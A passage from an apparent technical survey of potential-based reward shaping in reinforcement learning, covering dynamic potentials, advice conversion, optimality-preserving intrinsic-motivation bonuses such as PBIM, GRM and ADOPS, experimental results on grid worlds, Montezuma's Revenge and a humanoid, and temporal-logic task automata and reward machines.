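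In that experiment, the agents played the game several times per episode, so they soon lost the potential they had gained by mismatching. Grześ considers a version that ends after one round. If the designer puts a large enough potential on the mismatching outcome and does not reset it to 0 at the end, mismatching becomes a new equilibrium.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds two qualifications that matter for modern training systems, one of which concerns stored experience. Many algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose the buffer holds a step from A to B and a step from B to C, both recorded when Φ(B) was 1, and Φ(B) has since risen to 3. If the program updates only the potential of the state that each step enters, the step into B now adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while the step out of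 B still subtracts the old value of 1, or 0.9 after discounting, so the two terms no longer cancel and leave a surplus of 1.8.

The program can instead recalculate both terms of every stored step with the current potential. This gives ordinary fixed-potential shaping until the potential is revised. Each revision changes all the stored rewards, so the learner is trained on a succession of tasks that have the same optimal policies but different action values. The theorem does not establish whether a neural network will learn well under these changes. Bahrpeyma discusses a recent method that revises its potential using a vision-language model and invokes the 2012 proof. The published description does not specify which kind of recalculation the method uses, and neither kind supports the claim without a further argument.

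Bahrpeyma's other qualification concerns potentials that depend on the learner, such as its value estimates, stored experience or current policy. The shaping reward for a step then depends on what the agent has learned so far, which the state of the environment does not record. If a potential instead follows a fixed timetable, adding the time to the state is enough. For a potential computed from the learner, the state would have to include the learner's parameters and memory. Bahrpeyma argues that a result about this much larger process does not imply that shaping preserves the optimal policies of the original task. This gap in the proof does not show that such potentials mislead agents in practice. The shaping still cancels along any one run if each step uses the potentials in force at the time.

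### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

It is often easier to reward an action directly, as in "1 point for every step right or down", than to think of a potential that has the same effect. Harutyunyan and colleagues, who showed how badly that particular bonus can work in a grid world, also proposed a way to convert any bounded bonus into a potential. Call the bonus B(s, a). They looked for a potential on states and actions that satisfies

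γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a)

which rearranges to

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Averaged over the next state and action, this is the equation for the action values of a task whose reward is −B, so the agent can learn the potential like any other action values. In addition to its main table, it keeps a table for Φ, starts it at 0, and updates it by Sarsa with −B as the reward. At each step, its shaping reward is the difference between successive potentials, in the time-dependent form that Devlin and Kudenko introduced.

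This worked well in the experiments. When Behboudian and colleagues repeated them on the grid and on cart-pole, agents with the converted bonus learned faster than agents without advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues also argued that the conversion preserved the optimal policy. With a potential that depends on actions, the sum along a trajectory leaves −Φ₀(s₀, a₀). Since the table starts at 0, they concluded that this term is 0 and that the agent can choose the action with the highest learned value.

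Behboudian and colleagues found the flaw in this argument. The remainder is −Φ₀ only for a decision at the start of training. For a decision at a later step t, the future shaping rewards sum to −Φ_t(s, a), and by then the learned values of Φ_t differ between actions.

The effect appears even in a single decision. Action a ends the episode with a task reward of 1, action b ends it with 0, and bad advice gives b a bonus of 2. At first both potentials are 0 and the shaping has no effect. As the agent tries b, the potential of b approaches −2, so the shaping reward for b approaches 0 − (−2) = 2. The agent now earns 2 for b and 1 for a, as if the designer had added the raw bonus. The same happens in larger tasks. Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals B on average, because Φ was trained to make them equal. The original experiments did not test whether advice could lead the agent to a worse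 policy, so this failure went unnoticed.

A direct repair is to add the current potential back when choosing an action, as in look-ahead advice. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction to the method and confirmed that it restored policy invariance, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. A likely reason is that the correction removes the preference that the shaping has just introduced.

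Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) keeps advice out of the reward. The agent learns its action values from the task reward alone. When it chooses an action, it also considers the return it expects from the advice, multiplied by a weight. The weight starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount each episode until it reaches 0, where it stays. In experiments, PIES sped up learning when the advice was useful and still reached the optimal policy when the advice was misleading.

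The guarantee for PIES depends on the advice eventually disappearing, whereas a potential can stay in the reward permanently. The designer has to decide how fast to reduce the weight of the advice. If the weight falls too quickly, the agent gets little help, and if it falls too slowly, the agent may not have enough training left to unlearn bad advice.

### Bonuses for exploration

In tasks with very sparse reward, designers often add a bonus for exploring, known as intrinsic motivation. A simple version gives a larger bonus for states that the agent has visited less often. Random network distillation (RND), a version for large environments, trains one neural network to predict the output of another with fixed random weights. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states.

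Both bonuses depend on the agent's history, whereas the original theorem requires a bonus that depends only on a single step. They can also distract the agent. For instance, an agent rewarded for reaching places where it cannot predict what comes next can keep watching a screen of random images indefinitely.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced a conversion for such bonuses called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step, when PBIM deducts them all, adjusted for discounting. If γ = 0.9 and the agent earns bonuses of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode, the last step's deduction is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 ≈ 2.35. The discounted total is then 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 × 2.35, which is zero up to rounding.

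The potential Φ at each step is the negative of the discounted sum of the bonuses still to come before the episode ends. Nobody has to know that sum in advance, because the discounted next potential minus the current one equals the bonus for the current step.

The proof requires that episodes end and that the bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. At any decision, the deduction for future bonuses cancels them, leaving only the deduction for bonuses the agent has already received. The current action cannot change that amount, because those earlier bonuses do not depend on later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet the condition on later actions. An exception is "empowerment", which rewards the agent for being in states where its future actions strongly influence what happens.

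In a longer paper, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the method so that deductions can come earlier. Their generalised reward matching (GRM) uses a function m(t, i), the fraction of the bonus from step i that the agent pays back at step t. If F_i is the bonus at step i, the converted bonus at step t is

F_t − Σ m(t, i) F_i / γᵗ⁻ⁱ, summed over all i up to t

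If the condition on later actions still holds, two conditions on m are enough to preserve the optimal policies. The agent must give back each bonus exactly once in total by the end of the episode, and never before receiving it. One simple choice is a fixed delay D, where the agent gives back each bonus D steps later or at the end of the episode, whichever comes first. With D = 0 the bonuses cancel immediately and have no effect, while a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM covers every optimality-preserving reward that can be written as a difference of potentials in their episodic setting.

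They tested these methods in a small grid world where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus for entering a state was α divided by the number of visits to it in that episode. This bonus can make stalling worthwhile, because waiting in a cell keeps earning a little while delaying the goal costs little when γ is near 1. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the results were:

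| Method | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps until convergence |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | did not converge |
| Raw bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 634.7 | did not converge |
| PBIM, average bonus subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, delay 10, average subtracted | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, delay 1, average subtracted | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The agent with the raw bonus learned to reach the goal but wasted time on the way. Plain PBIM preserved the optimal policies, but the agent trained with it did not learn them. The PBIM bonuses were all positive until the last step, which brought a large penalty. Forbes and colleagues had warned that this pattern could teach an agent to avoid states near the end of an episode. Subtracting the average bonus from each bonus makes the final penalty zero on average, and with this change the agent learned faster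 than with the raw bonus.

### Montezuma's Revenge and ADOPS

Episodes in the grid world were short. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier optimality-preserving methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores without an exploration bonus. None of them beat the baseline agent, which used a raw RND bonus.

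PBIM never scored. Its final deduction divides early bonuses by γ raised to a power close to the number of steps in the episode. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, this multiplies them by up to about 10¹⁹. After such penalties the agent always stood still. GRM worked best with a delay of 1 but still scored significantly below the baseline, both with the average subtracted (p = 0.009) and without (p = 0.031).

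PIES scored well at first, but Forbes and colleagues had set the bonus's weight to reach zero halfway through training. The score fell rapidly as that point approached and never recovered. By the end of training it was below the baseline, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The agent apparently needed the bonus throughout this game, whereas PIES is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only once the bonus is removed.

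Their own method, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), leaves a bonus alone unless it would change which actions are preferable. The agent keeps separate estimates of the values it expects from the task reward and from the bonus. Write V_E and Q_E for the task values of the state and the action under the current policy, V_I for the bonus value of a state, and F for the bonus on the current step. ADOPS compares the total value of the state with the total value of the action:

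gap = [V_E(s) + V_I(s)] − [Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s′)]

If an action is worse than the current policy on the task alone (Q_E < V_E), its total value, including the bonus, should also be lower than the state's. ADOPS reduces the bonus where necessary to bring the action's total slightly below the state's. If the action is at least as good as the current policy on the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action's total is at least as high as the state's.

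For example, suppose the state is worth 1.0 on the task and 0.5 in bonuses, for a total of 1.5. An action worth 0.8 on the task and 1.2 in bonuses has a total of 2.0, so the bonus would lead the agent to choose a worse action. ADOPS therefore cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.5. If the same action were worth only 0.6 in bonuses, its total would be 1.4, and ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged.

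This works without fixed episodes and allows bonuses that depend on later actions, but the proof assumes accurate values and a training algorithm that converges only to "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is better under any mixture of the two. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent algorithm would find such a small improvement. That seems reasonable for an agent that keeps exploring, but the original theorem did not need this assumption about the learner.

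The requirement for accurate values is harder to meet, especially early in training, because an agent that has never scored has no basis for telling good actions from bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a variant, ADOPES, that starts with the raw bonus and phases in the correction until it applies in full at the end. All versions of ADOPS finished significantly above PIES. They also scored higher than the raw RND bonus, and for ADOPES the difference was significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method). The evidence is encouraging but modest, since it comes from one game and one kind of bonus, and the p-value is not far below the usual 0.05 threshold.

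### Why ADOPS does not contradict the theorem

ADOPS can preserve the optimal policies with a reward that is not potential-based, which may seem to conflict with the necessity half of the theorem. In a simple example from Forbes and colleagues, the shaping reward equals the task reward, so the agent receives double the task reward. The total shaping then depends on what the agent does, so the shaping reward cannot be potential-based in any task where actions matter. GRM would cancel the extra reward, while the ideal form of ADOPS would leave it unchanged.

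ADOPS does not conflict with the theorem, because the theorem concerns a shaping reward F fixed in advance. ADOPS computes its correction from the values of the task at hand, so a different task reward leads to a different F. Multiplying the task reward by a constant is consistent with the theorem for the same reason.

The counterexample for action-dependent bonuses shows how ADOPS differs from a fixed bonus. Actions a and b lead from s to the same next state, and a earns a bonus of 1. The task reward is 0.5 for b and 0 for a, and there are no later rewards. With a fixed bonus, a is worth 1 and b is worth 0.5, so the agent wrongly chooses a. Under ADOPS, if the current policy takes b, the state is worth 0.5 on the task and a is worth 0. The full bonus would raise a's total to 1, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.5, and b remains best. If the task reward were instead 0.5 for a and 0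 for b, and the policy took a, ADOPS would leave the bonus at 1.

The same step thus earns a bonus of just under 0.5 in one task and 1 in the other. No single F gives both bonuses, so the theorem does not rule ADOPS out. But the designer can no longer guess freely, as with potentials, because the correction in ADOPS is only as reliable as the agent's value estimates for that task.

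## Why the same optimum can be learned faster, slower or not at all

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but it does not guarantee that an agent will find one sooner. The theorem concerns the total reward over a whole trajectory. Shaping changes the individual rewards, and a learning algorithm updates its policy from these long before its value estimates are accurate. Two potentials that preserve the same optimal policies can therefore lead to very different training runs.

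### Two potentials on a lava grid

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the difference in a controlled experiment and chose their main comparisons and statistical tests before the runs began. Their agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains one neural network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate the value of each state.

The agent starts in one corner of a 9 × 9 grid and has 324 steps to reach the opposite corner. In the task SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening stands in the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no task reward. The layout changes every episode. The agent has no memory and sees only a window of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells.

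Both potentials are the negative distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, so they rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance and ignores obstacles, while the other uses the length of the shortest path around them. Each condition had 10 runs of 3 million steps, and the whole study had 160 runs. The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over training.

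| Task and view | Shaping | Mean area | Runs that never learned | Early deaths in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | none | 0.56 | 1 | 22.5% |
| | straight-line | 0.45 | 3 | 53.3% |
| | shortest-path | 0.84 | 0 | 28.9% |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | none | 0.44 | 2 | 18.7% |
| | straight-line | 0.45 | 1 | 58.2% |
| | shortest-path | 0.79 | 0 | 43.0% |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | none | 0.89 | 0 | – |
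| | straight-line | 0.90 | 0 | – |
| | shortest-path | 0.88 | 0 | – |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | none | 0.94 | 0 | – |
| | straight-line | 0.82 | 0 | – |
| | shortest-path | 0.65 | 3 | – |

Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential sped up learning compared with no shaping under both views, though the evidence is borderline for the wide view (p = 0.0499, after correction for multiple comparisons) and stronger for the narrow one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no reliable difference on LavaCrossing, and it slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the narrow view (p = 0.002).

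Agents trained without shaping on LavaCrossing rarely died but ran out of time, and 88 per cent of these timeouts came before the agent had crossed the lava. They struggled to find the opening, and the shortest-path potential rises along the route through it. With the wide view, agents trained on this potential timed out before crossing in 6 per cent of episodes, compared with 23 per cent for the straight-line potential. On SimpleCrossing, unshaped agents already succeeded nearly every time, so shaping could add little.

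The shortest-path potential also gave the agent information about the route that a designer may not be able to provide, because Khabibullaev and Dandekar computed it from the full map, which the agent never saw. They did not test how much the agent would have gained from receiving that information in another way. They found no evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less, though their estimates were imprecise.

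In the 20 failed runs with a naive bonus for progress measured by straight-line distance, an episode that ran out of time collected a total bonus of 11.0 to 11.5. Potential-based shaping with the same distance gave a total of 2.05 to 2.50.

### Why the lava looks attractive

Shaping more than doubled early deaths when the potential was the straight-line distance. The potential has to be 0 wherever an episode ends, and here it is negative everywhere else. A step from s into lava therefore earns

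γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s)

which is positive. Halfway to the goal in a straight line, the agent gets 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, the discounted shaping comes to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying gains nothing and forfeits the task reward. But an agent that has just started training has not yet learned this.

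The critic determines how long the confusion lasts. After each step, PPO compares the reward and the critic's estimate for the next state with its estimate for the current one. It makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the critic expected. If V is the correct value without shaping, the correct value with shaping is V − Φ. A critic that has learned this exactly gives the error

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

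and the potentials cancel. Shaping then has no effect on the update. If the critic instead starts with estimates near 0, the step into lava produces an error of about 0.5 and the step towards the goal an error of about 0.12. Shaping can thus help or harm a PPO agent only while its critic is inaccurate.

The reward for stepping into lava is probably not the only cause of the extra deaths, because the shortest-path potential also gives this reward yet led to far fewer deaths. The straight-line potential often rises straight across the lava, so it also rewards the agent for walking towards it. Lowering the potential of cells next to lava did not improve learning. Policy invariance does not protect against accidents during training, which would matter if the agent were a physical robot.

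### The reward for standing still

On SimpleCrossing with the narrow view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. The average area for the other seven was about 0.93, almost the same as without shaping. In the failed runs, the agent went round in loops until time ran out. To see what might encourage this, split the shaping reward into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

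The part in square brackets measures progress. The other part remains even if the agent turns on the spot or bumps into a wall. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = −1 at the start, this other part gives the agent a reward of 0.01 per step for staying there.

| Behaviour | Total reward without discounting | Total reward with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start for 324 steps | 3.24 | 0.96 |
| Reach the goal in 20 steps | about 2.0 | about 1.8 |

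Reaching the goal earns a much higher discounted return than timing out, as the theorem requires, but a lower undiscounted one. Khabibullaev and Dandekar saw this in the failed runs, where episodes that timed out collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward and successful ones collected 2.11 to 2.14.

To test whether this term caused the loops, they raised the potential of every non-terminal state by 1. Standing still then gave the agent a small negative shaping reward instead of a positive one. But 2 of 10 new runs still never learned, and on average the agents did worse than without shaping. The shift also affected the last step into the goal. On a shortest route of 12 moves, that step now has a shaping reward of −11/12, or about −0.92, which cancels nearly all of the task reward. So the experiment rules out the positive reward for standing still as the whole explanation, but it does not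 show that this reward is harmless.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. The critic has to learn V − Φ, and Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid. A critic that sees only 5 × 5 cells may never estimate that difference accurately.

The other candidate is reward normalisation. Their program divides each reward by a running measure of how widely returns vary, to keep the numbers in a range that suits a neural network. If this measure is σ when the agent enters a state and σ′ when it leaves, the two copies of that state's potential leave a remainder of

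γΦ/σ − γΦ/σ′

which is zero only if the measure has not changed. The remainder is small when the measure changes slowly. A larger effect may come from the shaping rewards themselves: if they make returns vary more, the program divides the task reward by a larger number too. Bahrpeyma suggests that developers track the task reward and the shaping reward separately, and consider normalising them separately.

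### Shifting the potential by a constant

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every potential changes no comparison between policies. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that it can still determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time. They looked at the first update that Q-learning makes for each action. If all estimates start at the same value q, the target for that update is the shaped reward plus γq. The estimate rises, and the agent favours the action, only if

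shaped reward > (1 − γ)q

For example, in the corridor with the ideal potential, Φ = V∗, a step right has a shaped reward of 0 and a step left from B has −0.171. With γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at −1, the threshold is −0.1, so a step right raises its estimate and a step left lowers it. With a starting value of −2, the threshold is −0.2 and both steps raise their estimates, so an agent that tries left first will keep stepping left until a random move makes it try right. With a starting value of 1, every action lowers its estimate at first, so the agent has to try them all. In a 25 × 25 grid with Φ = V∗, Müller and Kudenko found that agents starting from 1 or −1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps.

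Starting values are hard to set in a neural network, but shifting the potential has much the same effect as setting them. Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the reward for each step between such states by −(1 − γ)c. The designer can choose c to offset both the starting estimates and any constant reward the task gives on every step.

In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, each step has a reward of −1. With γ = 0.99, shifting the potential by −100 adds 1 to the reward at each step, which cancels that penalty. Müller and Kudenko trained a neural network on this task 10 times for each shift they tested. The networks solved the task reliably only with the unshifted potential and the shift of −100, and the shift of −100 produced the best policies.

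However, the potential of a terminal state must stay at 0, so a large negative shift adds a large reward for ending the episode. In a grid with γ = 0.95 and a reward of −1 per step, the recommended shift is about −20, and the agent collects about 20 extra whenever an episode ends, even if it ends only because time ran out. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

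Müller and Kudenko also derived a limit on the size of the potential. If estimates start at 0 and the goal is worth 1, every state next to the goal should have a potential below 1. Otherwise, the first step into the goal will look bad. The corridor's original potential broke this rule with Φ(C) = 2, which is why, after its first successful walk, the agent preferred stepping left from C.

A smoothly varying potential can also penalize small improvements. If Φ(s) is positive, the shaping reward is negative whenever the potential rises by less than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. With γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.9, this threshold is about 0.009. A robot that chooses an action every hundredth of a second may often improve by less than that per action.

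### A running humanoid

Much of the evidence for potential-based shaping comes from grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a simulated two-legged robot that had to run at a commanded speed and turning rate. Three scores measured how upright the torso was, how close the body was to a height of 0.6 metres, and how symmetrical the legs were. In direct shaping, the agent received each score as a reward on every step. In potential-based shaping, each score served as a potential, so the agent received only the change in it. A third group trained without the scores, and each group had ten runs.

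Agents reached similar performance with potential-based shaping, direct shaping and no shaping. Those with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher, but Jeon and colleagues call the gain marginal. Results with potential-based shaping also varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.946, against 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 without shaping.

The larger benefit was that the weights needed less tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each score from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, performance changed much less with potential-based shaping than with direct bonuses. At ten times the tuned weight, the direct bonus for an upright torso adds up to 50 to the reward per step, while matching the commanded speed adds at most 10. The agent then gives up speed to stay upright, even though a runner naturally leans and sways. A larger potential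 does not have this effect, because the reward the agent gains when the potential rises is subtracted when it falls.

In this comparison, training was unstable with the usual formula, so Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, while the learning algorithm still discounted by 0.99. This equals standard potential-based shaping plus a bonus of 0.01Φ(s′) on every step. They acknowledge that this change gives up exact policy invariance. The extra bonus is a hundredth of the one in the direct version at the same weight, which may be why the method remained robust.

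In other experiments, shaping made learning worse. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, added potential-based shaping to soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, on a set of simulated robot tasks. Over 30 runs per method, the shaped agents learned even less well than agents with the original reward. *RECREG* (2026) reports an experiment in a grid world, where the potential came from a finite-state machine that tracked progress through the task. Shaping made one algorithm slightly unstable and left it with a suboptimal policy. Another algorithm collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

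### What theory says about speed

The oldest of these accounts of when shaping helps, Laud and DeJong's *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), defines the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and a reward that shows whether the action was good. In the unshaped corridor, an agent at A is three steps from any such reward, but with Φ = V∗ the next reward is informative. According to Bahrpeyma's summary, Laud and DeJong showed that when the reward horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a "critical region" of states that the agent needs to explore, rather than on the size of the whole task.

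On this account, the optimal values should be the best potential. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this in a game between a broker and a trader for which the optimal values can be computed. It compared five pairs of PPO agents. Each pair had the same starting networks and market data, but only one agent was shaped with the optimal values. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and increased the spread of single-step rewards by about 75 per cent. Even a perfect potential did not reliably improve learning, though five pairs are too few to rule out either a useful gain or a loss.

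Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation. With Φ = V∗, an agent could act optimally by looking only one step ahead, but nothing in the shaped reward indicates this to the algorithm. It still tries to work out the consequences of each action far into the future. Their method therefore also shortens the agent's horizon. Given a guess h of the optimal values and a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent trains with

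reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

At λ = 0 the agent considers only the next step and relies on h for everything later. At λ = 1 it faces the original task. In the corridor with h = V∗ and λ = 0, stepping right from B is worth 0.9 and stepping left 0.729, so the agent makes the correct choice immediately.

This gives up policy invariance during training, since a bad guess can make a bad policy optimal. Cheng and colleagues proved that the agent's shortfall in the original task is the sum of two parts: how far it is from solving the shortened task, and a bias due to errors in h. Lowering λ makes the shortened task easier but can increase the bias, so the method raises λ towards 1 as the agent gains experience. Adding a constant to h changes neither part, so only the differences in h between states matter. In the robot tasks where potential-based shaping had failed, this method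 generally learned faster than the unshaped algorithm.

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proved a different kind of speed-up, for an algorithm that explores by assuming unfamiliar states are valuable until it learns otherwise. The designer supplies a guess of each state's value and a factor β, such that the true optimal value is never more than β times the guess. The algorithm never assumes a state is worth more than this product. Suppose an agent in the middle of a maze knows that going right is worth at least 0.5, the guess for every state on the left is 0.1, and β = 2. No state on the left can be worth more than 0.2, so the agent can leave that half unexplored. If the guesses are good enough to exclude most states, the dominant part of the learning effort depends only on the states that remain.

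The proof covers tasks with finitely many states. The algorithm uses the guess to limit value estimates and scale exploration bonuses, but never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Gupta and colleagues thus show that a good guess at the optimal values can greatly reduce exploration, but they don't establish whether adding the same guess as a potential will help a PPO agent.

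## Turning a temporal-logic task that ends into a reward

All the shaping methods so far assume that the designer already has a task reward. Without one, a program can derive a reward from a temporal-logic statement of the task. This is simplest for tasks that end, such as a delivery, because tasks that never end, such as a patrol, need additional techniques.

### Why the current state is not enough

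In a small example world, a wood cell, a middle cell and a factory cell lie in a row, and a lava cell lies below the middle one. The agent starts in the middle cell. Its task is to get wood, then reach the factory, and never touch lava.

As in the earlier task of visiting A before G, the right reward depends on which cells the agent has already visited. A step from the middle into the factory should earn 1 if the agent has visited the wood cell and 0 otherwise, but a reward of the form R(s, a, s′) must be the same in both cases. If it is 1, the best policy is to go straight to the factory.

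A policy that depends only on the cell has the same problem. From the middle cell, the agent should step left before it has the wood and right afterwards, but this policy must treat both cases the same way.

A designer could fix this example by adding "has wood" to the state. Working out by hand what the state has to record is much harder with a dozen subtasks, only some in a fixed order. If the task is written in temporal logic, a program can work this out instead.

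### Linear temporal logic over finite traces

The designer first chooses a list of propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step. Here they are "wood", "factory" and "lava", each true when the agent is in the cell of that name. A labelling function returns the propositions that are true at each step, and the sequence of these labels along a trajectory is its trace. If the agent starts in the middle, goes to wood, returns to the middle and then goes to factory, the trace is nothing, wood, nothing, factory.

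Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Computer scientists use it to specify how hardware and software should behave. Its original form describes infinite traces, and a variant called LTLf describes finite ones, which suit tasks that end. If φ and ψ are formulas, the main operators are:

| Formula | True at step t if |
|---|---|
| next φ | there is a step t + 1, and φ is true at it |
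| φ until ψ | ψ is true at t or at some later step, and φ is true at every step from t up to that one |
| eventually φ | φ is true at t or at some later step |
| always φ | φ is true at t and at every later step |

"Until" is enough to define the last two. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The example task is

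eventually (wood and eventually factory), and always (not lava)

The walk above satisfies the formula, because wood is true at the second step and factory is true later. Visiting the factory first and the wood second does not satisfy it, because no factory visit follows the wood. Without the nesting, "eventually wood and eventually factory" would allow either order.

Formulas of this kind can also leave the order of some steps open. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of building a bridge, for which the agent must collect wood and iron in any order and then use the factory. The formula for this task uses "and" to join two copies of the nested formula, one for wood and one for iron.

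### Building the task automaton

A program can turn any LTLf formula into a task automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the trace one label at a time and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Each state represents what the agent still has to do. The construction for the example task runs as follows.

The automaton starts in state q₀, where the whole formula remains to be satisfied. Visiting the factory changes nothing, because the agent still needs wood and then the factory. Visiting the wood cell leaves only "eventually factory, and always not lava". This is a different requirement, so it gets a new state, q₁. From q₁, more wood changes nothing, while the factory leads to q₂, where the trace satisfies the formula. Lava makes success impossible from any state, so it leads to a trap state, q₃, which the automaton never leaves.

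| State | Still to do | After wood | After factory | After lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | get wood, then reach the factory | q₁ | q₀ | q₃ |
| q₁ | reach the factory | q₁ | q₂ | q₃ |
| q₂ | nothing (accepting) | episode over | episode over | episode over |
| q₃ | cannot succeed (trap) | episode over | episode over | episode over |

If the episode continued after q₂, the agent could still touch lava and violate the formula. It could also collect the reward repeatedly, because the usual rule gives a reward whenever the trace so far satisfies the formula. Camacho and colleagues add a clause to one of their formulas to prevent a second reward, and ending the episode in q₂ has the same effect.

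In the worst case, the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, although Camacho and colleagues note that existing conversion tools work well in practice.

### The product process

The automaton supplies the missing memory. In the product process, each state pairs the agent's cell with the automaton's state. When the agent moves, the environment determines the next cell, the labelling function gives the label, and the automaton's table gives its next state. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the product process is an ordinary Markov decision process.

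The reward is now easy to write: 1 for a step that takes the automaton into q₂, and 0 for every other step. Entering the factory with the automaton in q₁ earns 1, while entering it in q₀ earns 0. Of the 16 possible pairs, the agent can reach only six, and in two of those the episode is over. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values of the other four are:

| Cell and automaton state | Best step | V∗ |
|---|---|---|
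| middle, q₀ | left, to the wood | 0.81 |
| factory, q₀ | back to the middle | 0.729 |
| wood, q₁ | right, to the middle | 0.9 |
| middle, q₁ | right, into the factory | 1 |

The middle cell appears twice, with a different best step each time. Any standard learning algorithm can find this policy, and the potential-based shaping theorem applies to the product process as it does to any other.

Without discounting, a policy's expected return in the product process equals its probability of completing the task. Discounting adds a preference for speed, which can outweigh reliability. With γ = 0.9, a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time in two steps has an expected return of 0.54, while one that succeeds 99 per cent of the time in ten steps has an expected return of 0.38.

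### Reward machines

A designer may want to reward several behaviours by different amounts. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) describes a reward as a set of pairs, each containing a formula and the amount given when the trace so far satisfies it. Camacho and colleagues showed how to combine such a set into one machine. They build an automaton for each formula, run the automata in parallel, and at each step add up the rewards of those that accept. The number of states in the combined machine is at most the product of the numbers of states in the separate automata, so three automata with four states each give at most 64.

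The result is a reward machine, a task automaton whose transitions carry numerical rewards. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general definition in which each state of the machine supplies a reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot uses. A designer can write the machine directly or generate it from formulas. Reward machines can express sequences, choices, loops and prohibitions, but because they have only finitely many states, they cannot express a reward that depends on counting without limit, such as the number of times the agent has visited a cell.

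Programmers usually hide the reward function from the agent, which receives only the rewards it returns. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that someone wrote the function, so the agent may as well use its structure. Their main method, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), does this by reusing each step the agent takes.

Suppose the agent steps from the middle into the factory without wood. In the real experience, the automaton stays in q₀ and the reward is 0. The program can also use the automaton's table to work out that the same step in q₁ would have moved the automaton to q₂ and earned a reward of 1. CRM gives the learning algorithm both experiences, so the agent learns how to finish the task before it has ever picked up wood. The extra experiences are accurate because the automaton's state doesn't affect how the agent moves between cells. Toro Icarte and colleagues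 proved that tabular Q-learning with CRM still converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

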